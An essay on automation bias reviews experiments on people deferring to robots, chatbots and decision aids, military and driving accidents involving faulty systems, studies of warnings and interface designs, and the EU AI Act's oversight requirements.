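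The drone experiments provide some evidence against the authority account, which holds that people obey the machine because it seems to be in charge. The robot told participants that the decision was theirs, and they still deferred to it. Holbrook and colleagues found that participants who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to change their answers, and concluded that participants deferred at least partly because they thought the robot was competent. But participants gave these ratings after the task and may have inferred the robot's intelligence from their own willingness to follow it.

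Comparisons between the robots provide better evidence because the researchers assigned them at random. In the first drone experiment, a life-sized robot in the room was no more persuasive than a projection of it. In the second, a talking humanoid persuaded people in 67.9% of disagreements, compared with 65.1% for a box-like machine that explained the task aloud and then gave its verdicts only as text. Neither physical presence nor social pressure can therefore explain most of the deference in that task. Both could matter more in an emergency like the staged fire, where the robot never told people that the choice was theirs.

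## What do real accidents show about reliance after known faults?

Accident inquiries cover the real danger that experiments have to leave out. The people involved often believed they were under attack. In several cases someone already knew about the machine's fault, but often that person was not the one who relied on the machine.

### The Patriot shoot-downs

Patriot is an American air-defence system that uses radar to track objects in the sky and a computer to classify them as aircraft or missiles. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on the system, explains that in semi-automatic mode Patriot cannot fire until an operator agrees, which makes it an automated advisor. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, so doing nothing has the same effect as accepting its advice.

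On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both airmen. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the computer had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The symbol on the crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

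If the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. But their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it had not focused on identifying false alarms. Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider airspace. They also lacked the codes for one of the IFF modes that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, and nothing in the cockpit had warned the airmen. The British board of inquiry listed eight contributory factors, and the training to trust the system was part of just one.

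The board found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement. US Central Command reached the same conclusion, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The board did not report that this crew had ever seen Patriot mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. But other people knew about the weaknesses. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the encrypted form of IFF had performed very poorly in the war and in many earlier training exercises. Its members were puzzled that nobody had fixed it. In 1992, after anecdotal reports of near misses in the 1991 Gulf War, Hawley warned the Army about using Patriot's automatic mode, but he says he "got nowhere".

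The Defense Science Board's figures also show why a crew should have doubted a missile warning. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions during the 30 days of the war, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the system had mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have given about four false warnings alongside the nine correct ones.

But Patriot worked well for its main purpose. It probably destroyed all nine missiles, and commanders feared that such missiles might carry chemical weapons. Holding fire could have led to many deaths, so firing on a doubtful track was not necessarily over-reliance.

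### The second aircraft

Hawley reports that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders put the Patriot launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. The commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target.

On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley says investigators later traced the false report to electromagnetic interference. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but he either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries under his command were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor's sensor searched for the ballistic missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

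US Central Command's summary, described in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), gave a different account. In that account, a Patriot battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a battery nearer the front did too. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

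If that is what happened, the operators probably gave too much weight to the agreement between the batteries. Two machines of the same type can make the same mistake for the same reason, so a report from a second Patriot battery is weaker confirmation than one from a different kind of sensor.

It is hard to choose between these accounts. Hawley explains how the launch happened, while the summary does not explain how operators mistook a plane for a much faster missile. But Hawley wrote 14 years later, and the Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had gone wrong.

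In Central Command's account, people accepted a false classification and ordered an attack because of it, whereas in Hawley's, the officer believed the false track but had not yet decided to fire. The safeguard that commanders had added after the first accident failed because it depended on the officer remembering which mode the batteries were in. Hawley still considers unwarranted reliance on automation a major cause of both shoot-downs, but his account of the second is also evidence that people can respond to a visible error with a poor remedy.

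Some Patriot operators do seem to have seen false tracks for themselves. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation by a CBS television station in Texas, examined the loss of the F/A-18. In a news article archived in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, Riggs describes being in a command post where screens showed missiles that were really friendly aircraft or nothing at all. He says a technician from the manufacturer ran in shouting, "Don't shoot!" The case for over-reliance would be stronger if the crews who fired on 2 April had seen such errors beforehand.

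The sources also differ on blame. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he could have stopped the attack after the launch. Central Command announced that no discipline was warranted. Commanders may have rejected the board's recommendation, so both accounts can be true. Hawley thought a reprimand was unfair because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

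After the second shoot-down, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Within two weeks, the military had gone from trusting the system too much to barely using it, even though its record against real missiles had not changed.

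The Army later taught operators to question Patriot's classifications and added incidents like those of 2003 to their training. Hawley says the most important change may be that the Army now accepts that the system can be wrong. But he says training is still too short, and operators move to other jobs before they become truly proficient.

### A cruiser with failing identification systems

More than 20 years later, another American crew shot down an American jet after trouble with its identification equipment. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces from Yemen were attacking ships with missiles and drones. Within about a minute, the cruiser fired one missile at each of two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed a plane-length or two behind its target.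 The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the IFF system and Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share information, had been failing for weeks. The strike group had done little about the IFF faults. On the night of the accident, Link 16 went down for about three hours and came back more than two hours before the ship fired. Investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working, along with distractions among the watch crew.

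The recovery of Link 16 may help explain this belief. A network that restarts after an outage can look repaired, just as the robot in the staged fire did to people who had heard that it had broken down.

The crew had other reasons to expect an attack. People on the ship thought all friendly aircraft had landed, and someone had labelled the two jets "unknown". Some radio messages had gone unanswered, and the Houthis had responded to American strikes that evening faster than expected.

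A crew that knows its IFF system often misses replies from friendly aircraft should treat silence as weaker evidence of an enemy. Suppose that ten friendly aircraft fly near a ship for every enemy one, and that enemies never reply. If the system misses replies from 5% of friendly aircraft, a silent aircraft has a 67% chance of being an enemy. If it misses replies from 40% of them, the chance is only 20%. A crew that knew of the fault but still read silence in the usual way would be far too confident that the aircraft was an enemy.

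Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators faulted people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the ship's technology and failing to spot warning signs or voice concerns. But they put most of the blame on the captain, whose decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". They concluded that all the information available to the crew, taken together, pointed against firing, which would make firing a commission error in the sense used here. The Navy blacked out much of the report, so outsiders can't easily check how strong the contrary evidence was.

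U.S. Fleet Forces Command's short summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), instead emphasizes too little joint training, too little cohesion in the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. It does not mention reliance on technology. The captain had lost awareness of the situation, and his team could not help him regain it. Better equipment might have prevented the accident, but so might a crew member who knew that the jets were still in the air and spoke up.

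### A driver who knew about the fault

The 2018 Tesla crash in Mountain View, California, is a clearer case of someone relying on a machine after personally seeing it fail. The driver had complained that his car's Autopilot system steered it towards a particular highway barrier. He later died when the car hit that barrier with Autopilot on. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane because of the system's limitations. It concluded that the driver had not reacted because he was probably distracted by a game on his phone and relied too much on Autopilot.

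The driver had seen the fault at the same place and on the same task, and he could have steered by hand. But Autopilot acts instead of advising, so he failed to stop a bad action rather than accepting a bad recommendation, which makes the case closer to complacency than to a commission error. Leaving Autopilot on might have been reasonable if he had watched the road closely near the barrier, but it was unreasonable to look away there.

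The crash does not show that the driver learned nothing from seeing the fault. He may have watched carefully at that spot on many other days, and correcting the car in time might have made the fault seem manageable. The Berlin operators became more careful after seeing their aid fail, but they had to stay careful for only a few hours, while a commuter has to do so on every trip.

Cases involving navigation devices usually reveal less about what the driver knew. *Understanding "Death by GPS"* (Lin and others, 2017) used news reports to study 158 such incidents. A driver who follows a wrong instruction into danger may never have seen the device fail before. Some drivers might have noticed a sign or the state of the road and still gone on, which would be a commission error even if the device had not visibly erred before. These incidents are evidence that people can follow bad directions in the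 real world, but they do not establish that people commonly do so after learning that a device is faulty.

### Disputed claims about Lavender

In 2024, +972 Magazine published claims by Israeli intelligence officers that a system called Lavender marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said that the military knew about 10% of Lavender's identifications were wrong, but that staff often spent only about 20 seconds checking a target before approving an attack. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently.

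If the officers' account is right, people acted on Lavender's output with little checking, even though its error rate was known. But knowing an overall error rate is different from seeing an error, because the rate does not show which identifications are wrong. The officers' behaviour would also not necessarily be automation bias. Commanders who knew the rate and allowed only 20 seconds per target would have chosen to accept the errors, and the staff would have been carrying out that policy whether or not they trusted Lavender. If the military's account is right, analysts did not substitute Lavender's output for their own judgment.

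### Counting over-reliance in a database

Ibrahim and colleagues tried to count cases of over-reliance in the AI Incident Database. They used three language models to classify each of 1,339 incidents, based on its title and description, by whether people had relied on AI without adequate checking. They counted only the 147 incidents (11%) that all three models classified as over-reliance. The number of these incidents per year rose as the use of AI spread, but their share of all incidents stayed fairly steady.

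To test the labels, one researcher classified 100 incidents by hand without seeing the models' answers. The two sets of labels matched for 78 incidents. The researcher agreed with about 70% of the models' over-reliance labels, and the models found about 70% of the cases that the researcher considered over-reliance. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.53.

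The researchers write that half of the 100 incidents came from those the models had labelled as over-reliance, but they report in their results that the models gave 37% that label. The other statistics fit 37%, so either the description of the sample or the results must be wrong.

If the results are right, the models missed 11 cases of over-reliance among the 63 incidents they had not labelled that way. At the same rates, the full database would contain about 310 cases, more than twice the published count. This estimate is rough, but it illustrates how much the total depends on missed cases. Ibrahim and colleagues consider the labels good enough to describe trends, but call for more human raters and a larger sample before making stronger claims.

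The models also had little text to work from. The AI Incident Database's entry for the F/A-18, *Incident 445*, describes the shoot-down in one sentence and wrongly calls Patriot the Navy's system. It mentions an operator who fired after the system misidentified the jet, but not the earlier loss of the Tornado or the launchers on standby. A separate automatic classification in the same entry lists AI as the main cause and categorizes the incident as a lack of capability or robustness. Hawley's account suggests this is at best part of the explanation.

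Even perfect labels would not show whether people kept relying on a machine after seeing it err, because the researchers' definition of over-reliance does not require that anyone had seen the machine make a mistake before. The definition is broad enough to cover both a missile crew and a lawyer who files a chatbot's invented citations.

### Why accidents cannot give a rate

To find out how often people follow a machine despite a known fault, researchers would have to count every time such a machine gave bad advice, including the times people rejected it, but accident files mostly contain cases that ended badly. The following made-up example shows how two very different groups of crews could leave the same record.

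| | Careful crews | Over-reliant crews |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms from a system with a known fault | 1,000 | 20 |
| Times the crew rejected the alarm | 990 | 10 |
| Times the crew fired | 10 | 10 |
| Fatal accidents | 2 | 2 |
| Share of false alarms followed | 1% | 50% |

An investigator who saw only the accidents would find two in each group, and in every accident the crew had followed a false alarm.

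People sometimes override these systems successfully, but they rarely record it. Investigators were already examining the Gettysburg's attacks on two jets, so they also recorded that it had held its fire on a third. The technician's shout is known because Riggs happened to be in the room. The reported near misses of 1991 remained anecdotes.

Accidents also make it hard to separate trust from other influences on a decision. The crew that shot down the Tornado trusted its system, but it was also missing equipment, had broad rules for firing and had about a minute to decide. A crew that distrusted the system might have fired too. People in the drone experiments deferred to a robot without being ordered to, but that does not show how much orders contribute to decisions in a real battery.

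Tests with working crews could provide better evidence, because testers know which tracks are false and can record good decisions as well as bad ones. Hawley writes that incidents like those of 2003 still happen when the Army tests new Patriot software, especially when events depart from the script and operators face situations they have not trained for. Testers could count how often crews follow false tracks before and after seeing the system make such a mistake, which cannot be measured from accident reports.

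## Does a warning that the system is faulty reduce reliance?

After weeks of faults, the crew of the Gettysburg believed that their identification systems were working. A warning on their screens might have corrected that belief, but in experiments many warnings hardly change what people do. A warning's effect depends largely on what people can learn from it.

| Notice | How it could help |
|---|---|
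| "This program can make mistakes" | Reminds her to check, but gives her no reason to check this route more than any other |
| "Traffic data offline since 14:00" | Gives her a reason to doubt every route until someone fixes the fault |
| "Often wrong about routes across the river" | Lets her check the risky routes and accept the rest |
| "60% confident in this route" | Lets her check the doubtful routes, if the percentages are accurate |
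| "No recommendation" | Leaves her with no advice to follow, so she has to choose for herself |

In the earlier example, one suggested route in ten was bad, and checking a traffic map saved a minute on average, so it was not worthwhile if it took two minutes. Reminding her that the program can err doesn't change this if she already knew it. But suppose 20 of every 100 routes cross the river, including eight of the ten bad ones. A river route then has a 40% chance of being bad, four times the average, so checking it saves four minutes on average. Checking one of the other 80 routes saves only 15 seconds. A warning about river routes therefore gives her good reason to check one route in five and accept the rest.

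A general notice can also lower people's trust in a machine without changing what they do. Suppose the dispatcher believes the program is right 95% of the time and that she would be right 80% of the time alone. If a notice lowers her estimate of the program's accuracy to 88%, following it is still the better choice. She also has no way to tell which of its answers to reject.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research relevant to the chatbots that companies, hospitals and employers offer. They point out that people can doubt an answer without checking it, or check it without finding the error. They describe an experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in AI but did not reduce the influence of specific false AI-generated claims.

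General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, but few of the studies tested an organisation's own chatbot. Few directly measured whether people doubted or checked the answers, so it is usually unclear whether a warning failed because people did not doubt the answer, did not check it or checked it badly.

### General reminders

In a follow-up to her gauge experiment, Skitka tested several reminders on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs as pilot and co-pilot. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. As before, the students knew that only the aid could be wrong and had nothing at stake beyond course credit, and Skitka mentions no feedback during the trials.

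Half of the students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction. Skitka's team also varied the training. Some students learned that they could check the aid's instructions, and others that they had to. The rest also had to check, but the team explained to them that people tend to over-rely on such aids and described the errors that result.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | Share |
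|---|---|---|
| Told they could check | 3.84 | 64% |
| Told they must check | 3.31 | 55% |
| Told they must check, with an explanation of automation bias | 2.59 | 43% |

Students who received the explanation made significantly fewer commission errors than those given either other form of training. Merely ordering students to check had no clear effect, nor did the "Verify" prompt or a second crew member. None of these measures helped students notice the events that the aid missed. Skitka does not report how the training affected responses to correct instructions, so the explanation may also have made students reject some good advice.

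Professional pilots may respond differently. *Aircrews and automation bias* (2001) examined training about automation bias and prompts to verify with professional crews in a cockpit. Skitka reports that automation bias was still a problem in companion research with pairs of pilots.

A warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes had no detectable effect in a trial with 186 medical students. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) asked each student to choose between two diagnoses in three written cases. The students then saw advice, attributed to ChatGPT, that always argued for the other diagnosis, and could change their answer. Those who saw the warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who did not.

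The cases were deliberately ambiguous, so the advice was not clearly wrong, and students who changed their diagnosis were not necessarily over-relying on it. Kıyak and colleagues also acknowledge that the students relied on the advice so little that a warning could hardly reduce their reliance further. The trial was less conclusive than its title suggests, because its margin of error means the warning could have moved the rate of changed diagnoses from 15% to anywhere between roughly 8% and 32%.

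Other experiments, including those with the armed drone and the Berlin operators, warned everybody, which makes the effect of the warning impossible to measure.

### Reminders and highlighting on chatbot advice

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared plain chatbot advice with three other ways of presenting it. They asked 400 people online to answer two logic questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test, and to estimate the contents of jars in two photographs. Participants answered, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o that the researchers had selected to be often wrong, and answered again. They could keep their first answer and could earn up to 26 cents in bonuses. They had no earlier errors to learn from, and the researchers mention neither a time limit nor feedback.

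Some participants got advice that ended with a reminder to verify it. Others saw the model's lower-confidence words highlighted in red or pink. Another group got hints that supported an answer without stating it. The table covers only cases where people's first answer differed from the advice. For the jars, people count as taking the advice if their answer moved more than halfway towards it.

| Version of the advice | LSAT: right advice taken | LSAT: wrong advice taken | Jars: helpful advice taken | Jars: unhelpful advice taken |
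|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 74% | 53% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 80% | 58% |
| Hints only | 58% | 37% | 45% | 45% |

The reminder worked best on the LSAT questions, where people took less wrong advice and slightly more right advice, but the evidence for this is weak. The increase in right advice taken could easily be due to chance, and the decrease in wrong advice taken was only borderline significant. The ratio between the two rates improved significantly, but this was the only significant improvement among the 12 such comparisons Bo and colleagues made across the tasks and versions. On the jar task, people who saw the reminder moved less towards the advice on average, but they did not become clearly better at telling good advice from bad.

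Blanchard and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. The results for the reminder suggest the opposite, if anything, since it changed people's answers somewhat but did not significantly lower their ratings of how accurate the advice seemed. Bo and colleagues also caution that people may learn to ignore a notice that appears with every answer.

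With highlighting, people took wrong LSAT advice 18 percentage points less often than with the plain version, and right advice 14 points less often, although the second difference could be due to chance. If these estimates are correct, highlighting prevents more switches to wrong answers than to right ones only when at least 44% of the advice people disagree with is wrong. And rejecting wrong advice improves the result only if the person's first answer was right. With a chatbot that is usually right, this kind of highlighting could easily do more harm than good.

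The highlighting may have failed to separate good advice from bad because it marked uncertainty about individual words rather than conclusions. A model can give "therefore" and "so" similar probabilities when its answer would be the same either way, or give a high probability to every word of a wrong answer. Participants saw what the colours meant but not how the researchers had chosen which words to highlight. They also rated highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than plain advice.

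### Warnings about where and when a machine fails

More specific information seems to help more. Blanchard and colleagues describe research by Cabrera and colleagues (2023) in which telling people where an AI tends to fail helped them detect its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three domains. Blanchard and colleagues call such information promising but say the evidence for it is still limited. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues (2025), people judged a language model's accuracy better when its explanations matched its internal confidence.

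Explaining a machine's errors can also make people rely on it too much. In the camouflage experiment, students who had heard why the program might go wrong relied on it more, even when they should not have. The results may differ because knowing why errors happen makes them seem excusable, while knowing where they happen lets people decide when to check.

There is less evidence about warnings that a machine is faulty now, although these may be the most useful kind in an emergency. The closest test was the staged fire, in which volunteers were told that the robot had broken down but not that it was still faulty. Researchers could run a better test by telling some people at the moment of choice that the robot's directions were unreliable, telling others nothing, and varying whether the directions were good. They could then measure how the warning changed people's willingness to follow both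 good and bad directions. The case of the Gettysburg's restarted network suggests that such a warning should also stay visible until someone has confirmed the repair.

### When the machine gives no advice

A system can also withhold advice, for example when it is likely to be wrong. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, 2026) tested how this affects the way people respond to the advice they do get. Their 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card, and could change each answer after seeing the AI's response.

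Participants made imaginary financial choices with no time limit, and never learned whether they or the AI had been right. Some got advice on every decision. The others had read that the AI would advise them only when its input was likely to be useful, and they saw "No advice available" on two decisions that the researchers had picked at random. The researchers made sure that all the advice was sound. The table shows how often participants accepted advice on the last two decisions, when everyone received it.

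| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their own financial expertise highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Withholding advice affected self-rated experts differently from everyone else, although the small fall among the others could be due to chance. The experts seem to have tired of constant advice. When their first answer was poor, their acceptance fell from 57% to 41% during the session if the AI always advised them, but did not fall if it sometimes withheld advice. Wolczynski and colleagues think that experts found selective advice less mentally demanding, but estimate that the reduced effort raised acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, so it explains little of the 15-point difference.

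The AI never gave wrong advice, so the experiment does not show whether people would also have accepted more of its errors. Withholding a wrong answer prevents people from following it, but may lead them to trust the remaining answers too much. If self-rated experts accepted wrong advice as readily as right advice, they would follow fewer wrong answers only if the AI withheld more than 28% of them.

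People must also be able to distinguish a lack of advice from an all-clear. The dispatcher would notice a missing route, but the ship's officer might take a silent collision alarm to mean that no boats were near. A system that withholds uncertain alarms could therefore cause more omission errors, so it would need to show when it cannot make a judgment.

### Making people check

Instead of warning people, designers can make it harder to accept advice without thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, an online experiment with 199 people. For each photographed meal, participants replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised, which participants could check against the photograph, and suggested replacements with reasons.

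Some participants had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Others saw it immediately, and some of them also saw the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever it was unsure. Taken together, the measures that delayed or hid the suggestion reduced over-reliance more than showing reasons or confidence did.

These measures did not eliminate over-reliance. People still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have chosen better alone. People also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The measures helped people who enjoy mental effort more than people who do not, so they may be less useful for people who are not inclined to check the system's suggestions.

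Later experiments suggest that answering first gives only partial protection. In the alien experiment, people under time pressure who answered first still accepted a good deal of bad advice, and they were hardly more accurate than those who saw the advice immediately. In the LSAT experiment, everyone answered first, but when the chatbot was wrong, those who saw plain advice still switched to its answer 56% of the time.

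The hints in that experiment made people work out the chatbot's answer for themselves. On the LSAT questions, this reduced acceptance of wrong advice from 56% to 37%, and reduced acceptance of right advice by less. On the jars, acceptance of helpful advice fell much further, from 80% to 45%. The paper doesn't mark this fall as statistically significant, though a fall this large normally would be significant in groups of this size. Relative to the time they took on their first answer, people also spent almost twice as long on the jar hints as others did on the plain advice. Some may have decided that the calculation was not worth the effort.

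Making advice easier to check may work better than making it harder to use. Blanchard and colleagues report that people relied less on a chatbot's wrong answers when it cited its sources, but that explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People can compare an answer with its source, while an explanation can make the answer seem complete without making it easier to check.

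### What is feasible in an emergency

Most of these measures take time. A 30-second wait would have used half the time the Patriot crew had to decide about the Tornado, and all the time people had to escape from the virtual office. Answering first added 14 seconds per alien for hurried participants. A dispatcher might have time for that, but someone standing in smoke might not.

People could form their own answer before the emergency instead. Someone who chooses an exit when they enter a building can later compare it with a robot's directions. Control-room staff could agree in advance which independent reading they need before acting on an alarm. Nobody in the staged fire had planned an escape route this way, so the experiment did not test whether doing so would help.

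Showing advice only on request would suit a dispatcher who knows her job, but it would be risky for a visitor in an unfamiliar building, who might not know that help was available.

A short warning at the moment of choice is also feasible. It might work best if it appeared with the robot's directions, as the successful messages in the virtual office did, and named an alternative, such as "Robot faulty. Use the marked exit." This is a guess, because those messages all encouraged people to follow the robot.

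If staff already know that a robot's directions are wrong, they can switch off its arrows instead of expecting frightened people to ignore them. Switching a machine off makes less sense when it is usually right and hard to replace, as the Patriot missile defense system is against ballistic missiles.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on their output, which the article calls automation bias. This applies particularly to systems that give information or recommendations for human decisions. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. These requirements apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

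The Act classifies programs that set priorities for dispatching ambulances as high-risk, but excludes systems used only for military purposes, such as Patriot. Article 14 was due to apply to the high-risk uses listed in the Act from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

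Skitka's training experiment is the most direct evidence on whether knowing about automation bias is enough to prevent it. Students who had just learned about the bias and had orders to check followed fewer wrong instructions than the others. But they still followed 43% of them, and they were no better at noticing what the aid had missed. An overseer who learned about automation bias months before it mattered would probably do no better.

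Article 14's other requirements could therefore matter more than its awareness requirement. Knowing a system's limitations can help people decide which advice to check, and the power to override advice is useful only if they have the time and information to recognise an error. A provider could try to meet the awareness requirement with a standing notice that the system can make mistakes, but this kind of warning has the least evidence behind it.

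## Do people keep believing a chatbot that has repeatedly been wrong?

Seeing a chatbot get several answers wrong in a row ought to teach people more than a standing notice that it can be wrong. The most direct test of whether people learn from such errors is a set of four experiments by Jones and colleagues, the first of which supplied the chance baseline explained earlier. People followed a chatbot less after a run of errors, but only if they saw the correct answers. Even then, people who were unsure of their own answer followed it more often than chance.

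### Four wrong answers in a row

The first experiment began with 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. One asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day had been half the size it reached on day 10. The options were day 5 and day 9 (the correct answer). The 123 psychology students got 49% of the questions right, about as many as they would have by guessing.

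Each student then had the five conversations, with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and saw the correct answer after each one. The first four were about questions the student had felt very sure about, two answered correctly and two incorrectly. Depending on the group, the chatbot argued for the correct answer on all four, on two or on none. On the fifth question, which the student had been unsure about, it always disagreed with the student. The instructions called the chatbot "an advisor" and warned that it might not always be correct.

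The conversations averaged little more than a minute. Students had to answer without looking anything up, so they could check the chatbot's arguments only by thinking about them.

On the fifth question, 95% of students switched to the chatbot's answer if it had been right every time, 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% (22 of 36) if it had always been wrong. Chance alone would have produced about 14 switches in the last group. The difference between the first and last groups was far too large to be due to chance, but the middle group did not differ clearly from either.

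These students knew the chatbot had a bad record. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how often it had been wrong at 5.6 and how likely they were to follow its advice in a real situation at 2.5. Yet most of them had just followed its advice, like the people in the maze who went back to a robot they said they did not trust.

The choice of final question explains much of this. On the fourth question, which students had felt sure about, 35% of those the always-wrong chatbot contradicted switched to its answer. On the fifth and final question, the rate rose to 61%, although the students had just seen another error. It rose because they had less reason to defend their own answer, not because they had regained trust in the chatbot. Jones and colleagues had picked that question to make any effect of persuasion as large as possible.

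The feedback had also given students a reason to doubt themselves, because it showed that they had been wrong on two of the four questions they had felt surest about. The chatbot had been wrong on all four, so they still had better reason to keep their own answer on the fifth, but less strongly than the chatbot's errors alone would suggest.

Whether the students who switched were over-relying on the chatbot depends on what they believed beforehand. Under the baseline formula, a confidence of 21% means about a 60% chance of being right, so a student with that confidence should switch if they think the chatbot is right more than 60% of the time. In the earlier table of beliefs about a guide, a person who had long seen a 95% success rate would still expect a 79% success rate after four failures in a row. A student who used chatbots every day might have started the experiment with a similar belief.

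But a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get four questions in a row wrong only about once in 160,000 attempts. Even a student with great faith in chatbots should have suspected that earlier chatbots' good record did not apply to this one. The extra switching was therefore probably over-reliance, although it involved only about eight students.

### What happens without feedback

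In the second experiment, 128 students went through the same procedure without seeing the correct answers. The chatbot's record made no difference to how often it persuaded them on the final question. It persuaded 90% of the students if it had always been right, 88% if it had been right half the time and 89% if it had always been wrong.

The design makes this less surprising. Each student had got two of the four questions right, so a chatbot that was always right agreed with the student on those two, and one that was always wrong agreed on the other two. To a student who felt sure of all four answers, both chatbots agreed twice and disagreed twice. Without feedback, students could tell which kind of chatbot they had only from the quality of its arguments.

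The chatbot's arguments did give students some clue to whether it was right. When it contradicted them during the first four conversations, it persuaded them 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% of the time if it was always wrong. Yet the students who had resisted its false claims were just as easy to persuade on the final question. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable.

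People can sometimes judge an advisor without feedback. In earlier research, people estimated the dates of historical events with advice from other people, and an advisor who dated the US Constitution to 1450 would have been obviously ignorant. The two-answer questions offered fewer such clues. The students' confidence was also a poor guide, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. An unreliable chatbot would be easier to spot on familiar subjects, where confident people are usually right and would notice it repeatedly contradicting them.

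However, many people ask chatbots about things they do not know, and may never find out whether the answer was right. Feedback on financial or career advice can take years and is hard to interpret. A job application, for example, may fail for reasons unrelated to the advice. People also cannot reliably judge the advice by how well the conversation seemed to go. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment on choosing a car in which people found a search tool based on a language model more satisfying than ordinary search, even when it made their decisions less accurate.

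### When people are sure of the right answer

The first two experiments took place at different times, so the students in them may have differed. For the third, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to see the correct answers or not. The advisor was either right on all of the first four questions or wrong on all of them. Some students talked to a chatbot, while others saw a one-line hint that named an answer without giving reasons.

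This time, the final question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The advisor always argued for the wrong answer, so any student who switched gave up a correct answer they had been nearly certain of.

The table gives the switch rates on the final question in all four experiments. The last two rows come from the fourth experiment, which compared a chatbot with human advisors. The chance rates for the second and fourth experiments come from applying the researchers' formula to people's average confidence.

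| Experiment and advisor | Confidence in own answer | Saw correct answers | Advisor always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, chatbot | 21% | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% | 40% |
| 2, chatbot | 23% | No | 90% | 88% | 89% | 39% |
| 3, chatbot | 95% | Yes | 67% | – | 21% | 3% |
| 3, chatbot | 95% | No | 38% | – | 48% | 3% |
| 3, one-line hint | 95% | Yes | 25% | – | 6% | 3% |
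| 3, one-line hint | 95% | No | 19% | – | 16% | 3% |
| 4, chatbot | 90% | Yes | 90% | 55% | – | 5% |
| 4, human | 90% | Yes | 51% | 45% | – | 5% |

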